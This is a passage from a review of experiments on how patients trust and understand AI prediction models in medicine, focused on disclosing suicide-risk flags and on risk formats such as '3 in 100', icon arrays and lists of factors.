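Everyone then rated nine statements from 0 to 10. Perfalk and colleagues summed the ratings of three statements expressing trust into a trust score out of 30, and of five expressing worry into a distrust score out of 50. Patients who had read about the model scored 5% higher on trust than those who had read about an ordinary decision, and 4% higher than those who had read nothing. Their distrust scores were 3% and 4% lower, respectively. These differences amount to about one and a half points out of 30 on trust and a little over two out of 50 on distrust. The two comparison groups hardly differed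 from each other, so the effect came from the content about models.

Perfalk and colleagues also give results for each statement. The worry that models would increase the risk of error fell most, by 0.8 of a point out of 10. Patients had been assured that staff use only reliable models, but had learned nothing else about how often models err. Worries about inequality, dependence on models and mistakes in patients' own records fell less, and chance could explain those falls. The median rating for wanting an explanation of a model's recommendation was 10 out of 10 in all three groups, so the slides had not satisfied that wish.

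The information seemed to increase trust mainly in women and in people with mood or anxiety disorders. Compared with the slides on an ordinary decision, the model slides raised women's trust by 2.1 points out of 30 and men's by 0.1. Perfalk and colleagues suggest that men, who reported knowing more about machine learning beforehand, had less to learn, and that people with psychosis tend to trust mental health staff less to begin with.

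Both subgroup results are less certain than they look. Men who read the model slides gained 1.1 points compared with men who read nothing, which is not far from the 1.6 points women gained on the same comparison. In the diagnostic group that showed little effect, only 186 of the 320 members had a psychotic disorder. The rest had personality, eating, developmental and other disorders, so the experiment provides little evidence about psychosis in particular.

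The experiment by Perfalk and colleagues provides even less evidence about the patients with most reason to be wary. The researchers did not invite anyone who was receiving coercive treatment. Participants also had to enter their name and social security number and agree to a link with their health records, which would deter people who worry about what psychiatric services do with data. The researchers note that correcting for non-response made no material difference in an earlier survey of the same population, but that survey was about wellbeing during the pandemic.

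### Eight facts on a label

The Danish experiment tested its slides as a single package, so it cannot show which part worked. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of a package separately in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*. Their group at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, had earlier discussed draft AI labels with heart patients.

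The 340 participants, all American volunteers, imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Each person saw 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels differed in eight facts, and each fact had two versions. Because the researchers varied the facts separately, they could estimate how much each fact raised the chance that people picked a device. The table gives these estimates in percentage points.

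| Fact on the label | Versions compared | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a regulator | Stated or absent | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Performance | High or low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by the patient's clinician | Stated or absent | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Added value over usual care | Stated or absent | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing | Opt-in or opt-out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | Stated or absent | 7.3 | 9.0 |
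| Validation | External or internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety checks | Proactive or reactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

External validation ranked near the bottom for its effect on trust. For a suicide model it would be among the most useful facts on the label, because accuracy often drops at a new hospital. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such facts were too abstract for laypeople, or that phrases like "tested and evaluated" sounded reassuring in either version. A hospital that included only the facts that raise trust most would leave validation off the label.

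In a second experiment, the same participants rated four labels one at a time. They agreed that the label was easy to read in 87% of the ratings and easy to understand in 84%, and found it too mentally demanding in 27%. None of the eight facts changed these ratings, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that people's preferences did not come from a failure to understand the labels.

Self-rated comprehension is too weak to support that conclusion. Nobody used questions with right answers to check whether participants could say what a label meant. The same paper suggests that people may have poorly understood the facts about privacy, validation and safety. The participants were also well educated, with 78% of those who reported their education having at least a bachelor's degree.

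The results suggest indirectly that understanding did matter. High performance raised trust by 22 points among people with high health literacy (skill in reading medical information) and by 11 points among those with low literacy. An honest performance figure therefore gives people with low health literacy less protection against trusting a poor device.

### Worse than a general practitioner

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, described an AI model's performance in words that require no arithmetic. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth photographs the rash and the model gives an initial diagnosis. Each participant compared six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair and rated how much they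 would trust each diagnosis.

The visits differed in six ways: how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI had learned from, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic and the local hospital had each approved it. Performance had four levels, from "worse than a general practitioner" to "better than a specialist".

The AI's performance had the largest effect. Compared with an AI that performed worse than a general practitioner, one that performed as well raised the chance that people chose a visit by 19 percentage points, one as good as a specialist by 25, and one better than a specialist by 33. A clinician's presence added 18 points, FDA approval and Mayo Clinic certification added 11 each, and certification by the local hospital added 8. Ratings of trust followed almost the same pattern.

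Performance ranked first partly because the researchers gave it the widest range. Nearly everyone would avoid an AI that is worse than an ordinary doctor. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added 13 points, less than a clinician's presence added. In the Mayo Clinic experiment, where performance had only two levels, approval and clinician oversight mattered about as much as performance. So people care a good deal about performance, but the ranking of facts differs between experiments.

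Visits were 12 points more popular if the AI had learned from data representative of the US population. But participants who read that the data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people reacted no differently from those who read nothing about the data. Participants may already have assumed such an imbalance, or may not have seen it as a warning about their own diagnosis. Women had more reason to be concerned, but weighed the features much as men did. A clinic whose suicide model works badly for American Indian patients could not rely on a line about training data to warn them, and would have to tell them directly that the flag means little for them.

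### Doctors who advertise AI

Information about AI has mostly raised trust so far, but Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, found that it lowered trust. They showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a fictional family doctor, like those on social media or billboards. One group's version did not mention AI, while the other three groups' versions said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

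Mentioning any kind of AI, even for paperwork, lowered ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness, competence and empathy, as well as willingness to make an appointment. On a scale from 1 to 5, trustworthiness was 3.88 when AI was not mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it was. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to as little as 3.15. The kind of AI made no significant difference. The fall in trustworthiness is about 6% of the scale's range, roughly as large as the Danish rise.

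The same researchers had already found this effect in medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read identical advice with different labels. They rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought AI had helped write it, even alongside a human doctor.

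The Danish result and the advertisement result can both be right, because the two teams compared different things. The people who saw advertisements learned only that the doctor used AI, while the Danish patients read what the model did, that staff checked it and that staff made the decisions. An advertisement is also trying to sell something, and a reader may wonder why a doctor would boast about software. People probably also react differently to a doctor they know than to a stranger's advertisement. In the Mayo group's earlier discussions, heart patients told Stroud and colleagues that learning about AI would not change their opinion of their doctor, which they based largely on knowing the doctor personally. Some said they might even think more highly of a doctor who kept up with technology.

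Reis and colleagues compared mentioning AI with not mentioning it. In Perfalk and colleagues' experiment, all 992 patients rated statements about machine learning, including those who had read nothing about it, so the comparison was between mentioning it with an explanation and mentioning it without one. Anna's clinic is choosing between saying nothing and giving an explanation, and neither experiment tested that choice. Together, they suggest that mentioning AI without explaining it lowers trust somewhat and that an explanation restores some of that trust, but whether it restores all of it is unknown.

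In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) gave 1,185 American adults short definitions of AI and of a "risk calculator", then described six medical decisions. In each, the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI. People trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds of trusting a recommendation instead of distrusting it were about 40% lower with AI than with a risk calculator. When the decision was whether to have a psychiatric evaluation because of risk factors for depression, 42% preferred the doctor alone, 40% the doctor with a calculator and 18% the doctor with AI.

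The definitions probably shaped these answers, as Rossi and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read that a risk calculator uses simple maths and can easily explain its result, whereas AI cannot always do so. But a model can fit both descriptions. The suicide model of about 100 weights adds up numbers, as a risk calculator does, but a program chose the weights using millions of records, as in the definition of AI. Anna's clinic could truthfully use either name, and it would probably get more trust by calling the same model a "risk calculator".

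Patients' trust also seems to depend on what the AI shows the doctor and when. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye clinic. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.00 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features in the images. In a second experiment with 570 people, this gap appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggestion together, but not when the doctor judged the images first. Participants worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor.

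A clinic using a depression screener could promise patients that the clinician will form a view before looking at the output. It could not honestly promise this for a suicide flag that appears in the clinician's schedule before the patient arrives, because the flag prompts the assessment.

### More trust and well-placed trust

Several of these teams treat higher trust as the aim. Perfalk and colleagues conclude that informing patients will be important when services introduce models, and Reis and colleagues advise doctors to emphasise the benefits of AI. Trying to raise trust makes sense only if the tool is trustworthy.

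Suppose Anna's clinician tells her how rarely the flags of a program like this are right and how many attempts it misses. The disclosure has worked if she then trusts the flag less, and something has gone wrong if she trusts it more, even though her score on a trust questionnaire would be higher. Trust is well placed when it matches how good the model is. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on how to evaluate AI that supports clinicians, likewise criticises research on clinicians' trust for usually assuming that more is better. It calls the right amount "calibrated" trust, which is different from the calibration of a model's probabilities.

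To find out whether disclosure produces well-placed trust, researchers have to vary the tool's accuracy and see whether trust changes with it. Perfalk and colleagues, Reis and colleagues, Rossi and colleagues, and Schaffernak and colleagues did not vary it. Perfalk and colleagues' slides would have applied equally well to an excellent model and a useless one, and patients' worry about errors would presumably have fallen either way.

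Zhu and colleagues and Bracic and colleagues gave people performance information, and in both experiments trust moved in the right direction. People shown a low-performing heart device trusted its results less, doubted it more and were less inclined to use it. People who read that the AI was worse than a general practitioner avoided it more than any other. This is decent evidence that laypeople can use performance information if it is presented clearly.

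These experiments are weaker evidence that patients would judge a psychiatric model correctly. The Mayo Clinic labels gave sensitivity and specificity but not how often an alert is right, so a suicide model could look impressive on such a label even if nearly all its flags were false alarms. Bracic and colleagues' wording avoids this problem. A clinic could take a similar approach and tell patients, in line with Spittal and colleagues' review, that suicide models are no better than older risk scales.

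People's trust also depended on facts that may have little to do with how well a tool works. On the heart labels, a regulator's approval raised trust about as much as high performance did, so a mediocre device with approval could be as attractive as a better one without it. A clinician's oversight also raised trust, but that trust is least justified for a suicide flag, because a clinician cannot easily check it.

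Participants were also less likely to trust the information on a label when it reported low performance. A clinic that tells patients its model performs poorly may therefore not gain their trust by being honest.

Trust still matters, because some distrust is excessive. If patients reject an accurate model because they wrongly think it makes the decisions, four reassuring slides help them. The Danish experiment cannot show whether it corrected excessive distrust or created excessive trust. Trust in the clinician is also separate from trust in the model. Anna might believe that her flag is probably a false alarm and still trust her clinician enough to answer the next question honestly, which is probably the best outcome the clinic could hope for. None of these teams gave people a real model's error rates and then measured trust in the model and trust in the clinician separately.

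### Imagined visits and immediate answers

In all these experiments, participants answered straight after reading. Perfalk and colleagues accept that the effect they found may have been short-lived. Patients who read the model slides typically spent less than two minutes longer on the whole survey than those who read nothing. Anna might know about the model through years of appointments, and one false alarm could change her opinion of it more than any slide would.

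Nearly all the situations were also imaginary, including the rash, the smartwatch and the family doctor. The Danish participants were real patients, but they judged models in general and, like the people in the surveys and interviews, received no result of their own. In the experiments that offered pairs of devices or visits, people had to choose one, so their choices show which they preferred but not whether they would have accepted either.

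Zhu and colleagues defend using imaginary devices on ethical grounds, because varying the performance figures for a real device would have meant giving some patients false ones. But researchers can vary whether patients hear the true figures without deceiving anyone. A clinic that already runs a suicide model could give half its patients a bare notice and the other half the same notice with the model's real error rates, then ask both groups what they think of the model and their clinician, and ask again a few months later.

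## Comprehension experiments: do patients understand what they are shown?

Patients can judge how much to trust a model only if they understand what staff tell them about it, and people can be wrong about whether they understand. Participants in the Mayo Clinic label study only rated how easy the labels were to understand, which is self-rated comprehension. Measuring comprehension requires a question with a right answer, such as "Of 100 people this program flags, about how many will attempt suicide in the next three months?" If Anna says she understands her flag but answers "most of them", her measured comprehension is poor despite her high self-rating.

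Few experiments of either kind involve psychiatric models. Most of the evidence comes from diabetes, fertility treatment, childbirth, infection tests and other areas of medicine.

### Knowing what to do with a depression score

Desai, Harkins and colleagues (2023) ran the main psychiatric experiment, reported in *Visualizing machine learning-based predictions of postpartum depression risk for lay audiences*. They recruited 504 English-speaking women aged 18 to 45 through an online survey platform and showed them risks of postpartum depression like those a machine-learning model produces. They used four levels of risk and four formats: text alone, a number alone, a number line with a continuous gradient, and a number line divided into segments. For each format she saw, a woman answered questions about which action the result called for, how high the risk seemed, whether she would seek care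 and how much she trusted her obstetric team.

Women chose the right action 93% of the time, and the format made no significant difference, probably because the task was too easy to show which format is clearest. As the level of risk rose, women perceived more risk, were more likely to agree to treatment and trusted their obstetric team more. No format consistently produced the highest perceived risk, the most trust or the strongest intention to seek care. Women most often preferred the gradient line (43%).

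The rise in trust is odd, because a high score is not evidence of how good the model is. Desai and colleagues recommend choosing a format based on what the clinic wants people to do with the score, which is sensible if the goal is to get women to a follow-up appointment.

The experiment tested whether women knew what to do, not whether they understood the model's errors. A woman can correctly answer that a high result calls for a referral and still believe she is almost certain to become depressed. With the postpartum model of Clapp and colleagues, 72 of every 100 people flagged did not become depressed.

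### Feeling informed

People can feel that they understand a medical decision without being able to explain it. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) ran five experiments with a total of 2,699 people. Participants thought they understood doctors' decisions better than algorithms' decisions, which made them less willing to use an algorithm, but they overestimated how well they understood the doctors' decisions. Brief explanations of how an algorithm decides raised both self-rated understanding and willingness to use it. A sixth study, with a sample of 14,013, used Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app and found that such explanations also worked outside the laboratory.

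This result would please a company selling an app, but a clinic should be wary of it, because the effect Cadario and colleagues report is on how well people felt they understood. A leaflet could make Anna more comfortable with the suicide model by making her feel informed, whether or not she could say what a flag means. The finding about doctors may also help explain why patients demand reasons from AI but seldom ask how a psychiatrist reached a judgement.

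Two small studies compared people's self-rated understanding with their scores on comprehension questions, with opposite results about which was higher. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) studied OPIS, a public website that estimates the chance of a live birth over six cycles of IVF. Eleven people with experience of IVF rated how well they understood the website's graph, then answered questions about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average self-rating was 0.86 and their average score was 0.76. People who felt they understood more also trusted the tool more, with a strong correlation of 0.75, but they did not score better on the questions. The correlation between self-rating and score was −0.4, which could easily be chance in a group of 11.

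Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, found that people can underestimate how well they understand a risk prediction. Their 15 participants explored a screen that presented an invented patient's risk of type 2 diabetes as if it were their own. The screen compared the risk with the population average, charted the factors behind it and reported the model's accuracy. Participants rated their understanding of each part from 1 to 5, then answered interview questions about it, which the researchers scored. Of the nine people with both ratings and scores, six understood the main display better than they had thought, and eight understood the adjustable controls better than they had thought. One person scored much lower than their own rating on both.

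The results from these nine people are weak evidence about patients in general, because the researchers recruited lab-mates, classmates and relatives, most of whom had a background in science or technology. Comparing a person's confidence with a researcher's mark is also shaky, because the two measure different things even though both run from 1 to 5. A modest person who gives herself a 3 and earns a 4 may not have misjudged how well she understood.

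The interviews were more informative than the scores. Some participants did not know whether the percentage meant that the patient had diabetes now or might develop it later, and one asked whether it covered ten years or a lifetime. Another did not know what "T2D" stood for. A suicide model's output can cause the same confusion. Anna's 3% means little until she hears that it covers the next 90 days.

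Plainer wording can raise measured comprehension, but the gain may be small. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 803 people, half of whom were given a radiologist's report on a brain scan and half a version that ChatGPT had simplified. The average quiz score was 5.61 out of 7 with the original report and 5.78 with the simplified one, a small effect of about 0.12 standard deviations. Most participants had a degree, so they had little room to improve.

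Anxiety was the same in both groups. Across all participants, those who understood the report better were slightly more anxious (a correlation of 0.18). This is a reason not to assume that explaining a risk more clearly will calm people, though it does not show that understanding causes anxiety.

### "3 in 100" or "1 in 33"

A clinician who decides to tell Anna her probability can say 3%, 3 in 100 or about 1 in 33. The most thorough evidence on this choice comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of ways to present health numbers to laypeople. It grades the strength of the evidence for each conclusion and reports its conclusions about single probabilities in two papers.

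Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that a risk seems larger when it is written as "1 in X". Of 22 findings that compared this form with others, 16 showed the effect. They also found strong evidence that a risk seems equally large whether it is written as a percentage or as a rate such as "3 in 100".

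Most of the patients and GPs whom Moriarty and colleagues interviewed about depression preferred "1 in 10" to "10%", but the "1 in 10" format tends to make a risk seem larger. A clinic that wants to inform Anna without alarming her should say "3 in 100". It need not worry much about disappointing her, because Ancker and colleagues found only weak evidence about which formats patients prefer, and none that their preferences are stable.

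The evidence on comprehension is thinner. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) collected 218 findings from 99 articles in which people had to find, remember, compare, classify or calculate with a probability. Most of the evidence was weak or insufficient because the studies' designs differed too much to compare. One strong experiment found that people could pick out percentages more easily than rates, another found no difference, and two more contradicted each other.

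Some of the firmer conclusions are useful in a clinic. People calculate better with rates that share a denominator. In the worked example with 10,000 patients, a clinician could say that about 92 in 1,000 flagged patients and 5 in 1,000 unflagged patients have the event, which is easier to compare than 1 in 11 and 1 in 190. A large experiment in the review also found that people remembered percentages best as whole numbers and less well with each added decimal place.

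Very small risks are harder to express. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) ran four online surveys with 5,520 people in the UK, some of whom imagined risks as low as 1 in 10,000. They recommend giving mainly the percentage, along with the expected number of people out of 10,000, which makes the risk feel higher and so balances the percentage. They also suggest describing example people at different levels of risk. Most of the effects were small. A clinic could give both numbers for suicide deaths, where a flag may mean a 0.3% chance, or 30 in 10,000. Describing example people seems riskier, since a suicidal person who does not resemble the typical high-risk patient might conclude that she is safe.

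### Working out what a flag means

Researchers sometimes use the term "natural frequencies" for any statement like "3 out of 100 people". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article about bone fractures, uses it this way and says that such statements are consistently easier to understand than percentages. The review by Ancker and colleagues does not support such a firm claim about single probabilities. It reserves the term for a linked set of counts from one group of people. For example, the model flags 545 of 10,000 patients, and 50 of those 545 have the event.

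Linked counts help with the harder task of working out positive predictive value from a model's error rates. People who do this from percentages often make one of two mistakes. In the inverse fallacy, they mistake sensitivity for positive predictive value. If Anna heard that a model catches 42% of attempts, she might think that being flagged means she has a 42% chance of making one, when about 5% of flagged visits are followed by an attempt. In base-rate neglect, people forget how rare the event is and assume that a positive result makes it nearly certain.

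*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, a 2016 conference paper by McDowell and Jacobs, brought together 20 years of research comparing percentages with linked counts. Both medical professionals and the public do badly with percentages and better with linked counts.

A format that people understand better can still leave most of them with the wrong answer. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 randomised trial, gave 329 students information about an infection test both as natural frequencies (linked counts) and as odds with likelihood ratios, which make the calculation quick for a trained person. With the counts, 36.2% of the students worked out the positive predictive value correctly, compared with 21.6% with the odds. They also found the counts much more comprehensible (a median rating of 19,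 against −15 for odds).

The students also judged the same test significantly more accurate when they read about it in odds. A developer could therefore make a model look more accurate by presenting correct figures as odds.

These experiments make people calculate something that a clinician could simply tell them. If Anna's clinician gives her the positive predictive value, she doesn't need to combine sensitivity with a base rate. The more relevant test is whether patients who are given that value can say what it means, and researchers have studied this much less. The part of Making Numbers Meaningful on positive test results might settle some of this, but it was still in development when Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) wrote their editorial, *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*.

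### Pictures of 100 people

An icon array is a grid of small figures, usually 100, with some in a different colour to represent the people who have the event. Older research supports their use. *Evidence based risk communication*, a systematic review of 91 studies covering research up to 2014, concluded that icon arrays and bar graphs improved patients' understanding and satisfaction.

Making Numbers Meaningful, which graded the evidence more strictly, supports narrower claims. People remember a risk better from an array of human figures than from one of plain blocks. They calculate better with a bar chart that has numbers on it than with either the chart or the numbers alone. Leaving the unaffected people out of an array, for example by showing 3 coloured figures without the other 97, changes how large the risk seems.

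A British experiment on childbirth measured how much people's understanding of risk depends on the type of picture they see. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* (Bradley, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 858 people, mostly mothers and pregnant women, to one of seven formats: arrays of 10 or 100 human figures, arrays of 10 or 100 circles, bar charts, pie charts or words. Participants saw four pairs of risks and said which risk in each pair was larger.

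People scored well with all seven formats. The 100-person array had the highest average score, 97.5%, but the next best had 95.8%, and the difference could be due to chance. The formats differed most clearly when people compared 2 in 100 with 4 in 100. With 10 figures, 15% chose the wrong one, and with 100 figures only 2% did. A grid of 10 can't show a 2% risk using whole figures, and most of the numbers in a conversation about suicide risk are that small.

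Self-rated and measured comprehension did not match in this experiment either. The 10-person array was the favourite among people who had answered none or only two of the four arithmetic questions correctly, but they compared risks more accurately with the 100-person one. These groups must have been small, since 70% of all participants answered every arithmetic question correctly and 86% had been to university. The experiment therefore provides the least evidence about the patients who most need a good picture.

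Picking the larger of two risks is also easy. Bradley and colleagues asked participants how surprised they would be if the event happened to them, but not what a risk of 2 in 100 would mean for one person.

An array of 100 figures works for a positive predictive value of 5 in 100, with 5 figures in one colour and 95 in another, but showing 0.3% would take 1,000 figures. Animation does not seem to help, so a printed sheet is probably enough. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found 24 studies of animated or interactive graphics among 181 on health graphics, and no strong evidence that these work better than still pictures. In some experiments people did worse with the animated or interactive graphics. Some researchers have shown that animation helps people interpret a positive screening test,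 but they mostly compared it with numbers alone, so a still picture might have worked as well.

### Showing that the number is uncertain

Anna's 3% is uncertain in two ways that patients can easily confuse. Even if the figure is exactly right, nobody knows whether she will be among the 3 in 100 who have the predicted outcome or the 97 who don't. The figure may also be wrong, because another sound model might have given 2% or 6%.

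Several teams have tried to convey the first kind by scattering the coloured figures in an icon array at random, or by making them move, instead of grouping them in a corner. Ancker and colleagues report that moving figures did not change how large people thought the risk was, make the information more credible or improve answers to knowledge questions. In one experiment, people did worse with the moving figures and preferred the still ones.

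The second kind calls for a range, as Riley and colleagues recommend, but very few studies have tested whether patients understand ranges. Only 5 of the 218 comprehension findings in Making Numbers Meaningful concern ways of showing uncertainty, and they produced no conclusion with moderate or strong evidence. In a related finding, people were worse at identifying information from a one-sided band, such as "up to a 1 in 10 chance", than from a plain rate.

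A clinician could tell Anna that the program's estimate is 3 in 100 and that a similar program might have given 2 or 6. This explanation is honest and short. She may take it as candour, remember only the 6, or decide that the program is guesswork, and no experiment has yet shown which reaction is most likely.

### Lists of the factors behind a score

Patients say they want to know the factors behind their own risk, and software can list them. For a logistic regression, it lists the items in the patient's record that added most to the risk score. For a more complicated model, a separate method estimates how much each item changed the output.

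Much less is known about what patients make of these lists. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a real AI system. Of the 274 health care papers it started with, 84 had no evaluation with users and 39 did not evaluate the explanation. Participants in the 82 studies included clinicians as well as patients. The studies mostly measured understanding, trust and performance, but researchers do not agree on how to define or measure these. The review offers a framework and guidelines for future evaluations, so a clinic cannot learn from it how much an explanation would help a patient.

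In the diabetes study, people struggled with the list of factors, a chart titled "Top Risk Drivers" with bars showing how each factor raised or lowered the estimate from the population average. One participant thought the chart would be "not helpful at all" to an average person, and another said it made sense only after some thought.

A worse problem arose when participants, at the researchers' invitation, tested "what if" scenarios by moving the controls for age, weight and smoking. One participant found that lowering the weight raised the predicted risk, and another found that smoking had no effect on it. Both trusted the tool less as a result, and a third planned to look up whether the finding about weight was true.

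They were seeing a property of the model, not a medical discovery. When a participant lowered the weight, everything else in the record stayed the same, including cholesterol, which tends to change along with weight. The model could only estimate how common diabetes was among people with that unusual combination, and it may have learned from few such people. Ngai and colleagues recognise this and suggest controls that let related measurements move together, or that let people adjust diet and exercise. Such controls would make the screen look even more like a source of advice, so they would be safe only if the model estimated what happens to people who change their habits. There is also little reason to expect much from them, because Ancker and colleagues describe two earlier calculators, for bowel cancer and diabetes, that let people alter their own risk factors, and neither gave users a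 significantly more accurate sense of their risk.

Participants had good reasons to interpret the model causally. In ordinary medical advice, a risk factor is usually something worth changing. The word "driver" implies a cause, and a slider suggests that changing a factor would change the outcome.

In psychiatry this mistake could be dangerous, because treatment is often a predictor. The inputs to the suicide models include psychiatric drugs, which people with worse illness are more likely to take. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a suicide attempt by a fifth (an invented figure) in both severe and mild depression.

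| | Taking the drug | Attempts | Not taking it | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | 800 | 64 (8%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Mild depression | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | 8,000 | 80 (1%) |
| Everyone | 1,800 | 72 (4%) | 8,200 | 100 (1.2%) |

Overall, people who take the antidepressant attempt suicide more than three times as often as people who do not. A model with no good measure of severity will correctly learn that a prescription signals high risk. But if Anna reads "antidepressant prescription" at the top of her list and stops taking the drug, her risk goes up. Clinics that give patients such a list should explain beside each treatment that the people who receive it were already more unwell and that stopping it could do harm. Leaving treatments off the list would be simpler but would misrepresent how the model works.

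Patients also notice which factors a model leaves out, and a list of the factors it uses cannot explain why. Apart from display faults, the most common theme in comments from users of the IVF website was why the tool had ignored something that mattered to them. One woman with severe endometriosis, a disease that can reduce fertility, concluded that she should not rely on the result. The developers had considered endometriosis and dropped it because it did not help to predict a live birth, but the website did not say so.

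Sivaprasad and colleagues distinguish factors that the developers tested and dropped, factors that earlier research had ruled out, factors with too little data, and factors that the model has no information about. Anna's job loss last month is in the last group. It may well matter to her risk, and her clinician should ask about it because the model could not take it into account.

### Asking the patient to explain it back

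Teach-back is a way to measure comprehension during an appointment. The clinician explains something, asks the patient to repeat it in her own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. Clinicians usually present it as a check on their own explanation, so that the patient does not feel she is taking an exam. Li and colleagues' untested disclosure procedure includes teach-back.

A clinician might tell Anna that a program flagged her visit, then explain how few flagged visits are followed by a suicide attempt or other self-harm, and how many visits that are followed by one the program fails to flag. The clinician could then say, "I'm not sure I put that clearly. What would you tell your sister it means?" If Anna says that the computer thinks she is going to kill herself, the clinician has found a misunderstanding that a rating of "easy to understand" would have hidden, and can correct it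 before she goes home.

The interviews in the diabetes study came close to teach-back. Ngai and colleagues asked participants to say in their own words what their estimated risk meant, and to explain the terms "false alarms" and "missed cases", which the screen used to introduce the model's precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). They warn that even these everyday phrases may be hard for some people. They used the answers to score participants, whereas in teach-back the clinician uses them to fix the explanation. None of the experiments here compared teach-back with an ordinary explanation of a prediction model, so its value for this purpose is plausible but unproven.

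Teach-back also depends on the clinician knowing the right answer. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed to work out what a positive breast cancer test means, and reports that physicians as a group overestimate positive predictive value. A psychiatrist who believes that most flags are correct will accept the same belief from a patient, so staff need the actual share of correct flags in writing, on something like the card Kaiser Permanente Washington gave its clinicians.

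### False alarms and missed cases

None of these studies tested whether patients understood how often a psychiatric model raises a false alarm or misses a case. Such a study may exist, but the closest psychiatric work had other aims. *Users' perceptions about receiving personalized depression risk information* reports interviews with 40 Canadians who had received their own risk of depression. It covers why they wanted this information, what they thought of it, what they did with it, and how to communicate it better. Krishnamurti and colleagues, whose screener predicts depression in pregnancy, asked women whether they found it acceptable and comfortable.

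The table groups the experiments by the kind of comprehension they tested. Only the diabetes study required people to explain a model's errors.

| Study | Subject | Measured comprehension | Self-rated comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Postpartum depression score | Choosing the recommended action | Not reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | Heart-device labels | None | Ease of understanding |
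| Cadario and colleagues | Doctors' and algorithms' decisions | Whether people understood doctors as well as they felt they did | Yes, and explanations raised it |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | IVF prediction | Questions about a graph | Yes |
| Ngai and colleagues | Diabetes risk | Explaining the display, including its errors, in their own words | Yes |
| Alarifi and colleagues | Brain scan report | Quiz | Not reported |
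| *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* | Infection test | Working out positive predictive value | Yes |
| Bradley and colleagues | Risks in childbirth | Picking the larger of two risks | Ease of understanding |

Patients may also not think to ask about errors. In the IVF study, only one participant raised the model's accuracy unprompted, but when the researchers offered a list of questions, 8 of the 11 chose one about the model's performance or its data. A clinic that waits for patients to ask how often its model is wrong may mistakenly conclude that they do not want to know.

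Anna's clinician can truthfully tell her that about 5 of every 100 flagged visits come before an attempt or other self-harm and about 95 do not. This wording follows most of the advice that the research supports. It uses whole numbers with the same denominator, avoids the "1 in X" form and spares her the calculation. Nobody has yet checked whether a patient who hears it, perhaps while depressed and frightened, leaves believing that an attempt is unlikely.

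## Clinical trials in which patients saw the model's output

The comprehension experiments mostly used invented risks. To learn how receiving their own results affects people, researchers have to show real outputs to some people and not to others, then follow both groups for months. Two trials have done this. In DISCOVER, a German trial, people read the result of an online depression screen on their own. In PETRUSHKA, which ran in Brazil, Canada and the UK, patients and their clinicians looked together at a list of antidepressants that a model had ranked for each patient.

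### A depression result on a screen

In *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)*, Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues (2024) tested whether automatically giving people their screening result would help those whose depression had gone unnoticed. They advertised a study on stress and wellbeing, and 4,878 people completed the PHQ-9 online. A score of 10 or more out of 27 counted as positive, which flagged possible depression. The trial enrolled the 1,178 people who screened positive and had received neither a diagnosis of depression nor treatment for it in the past year.

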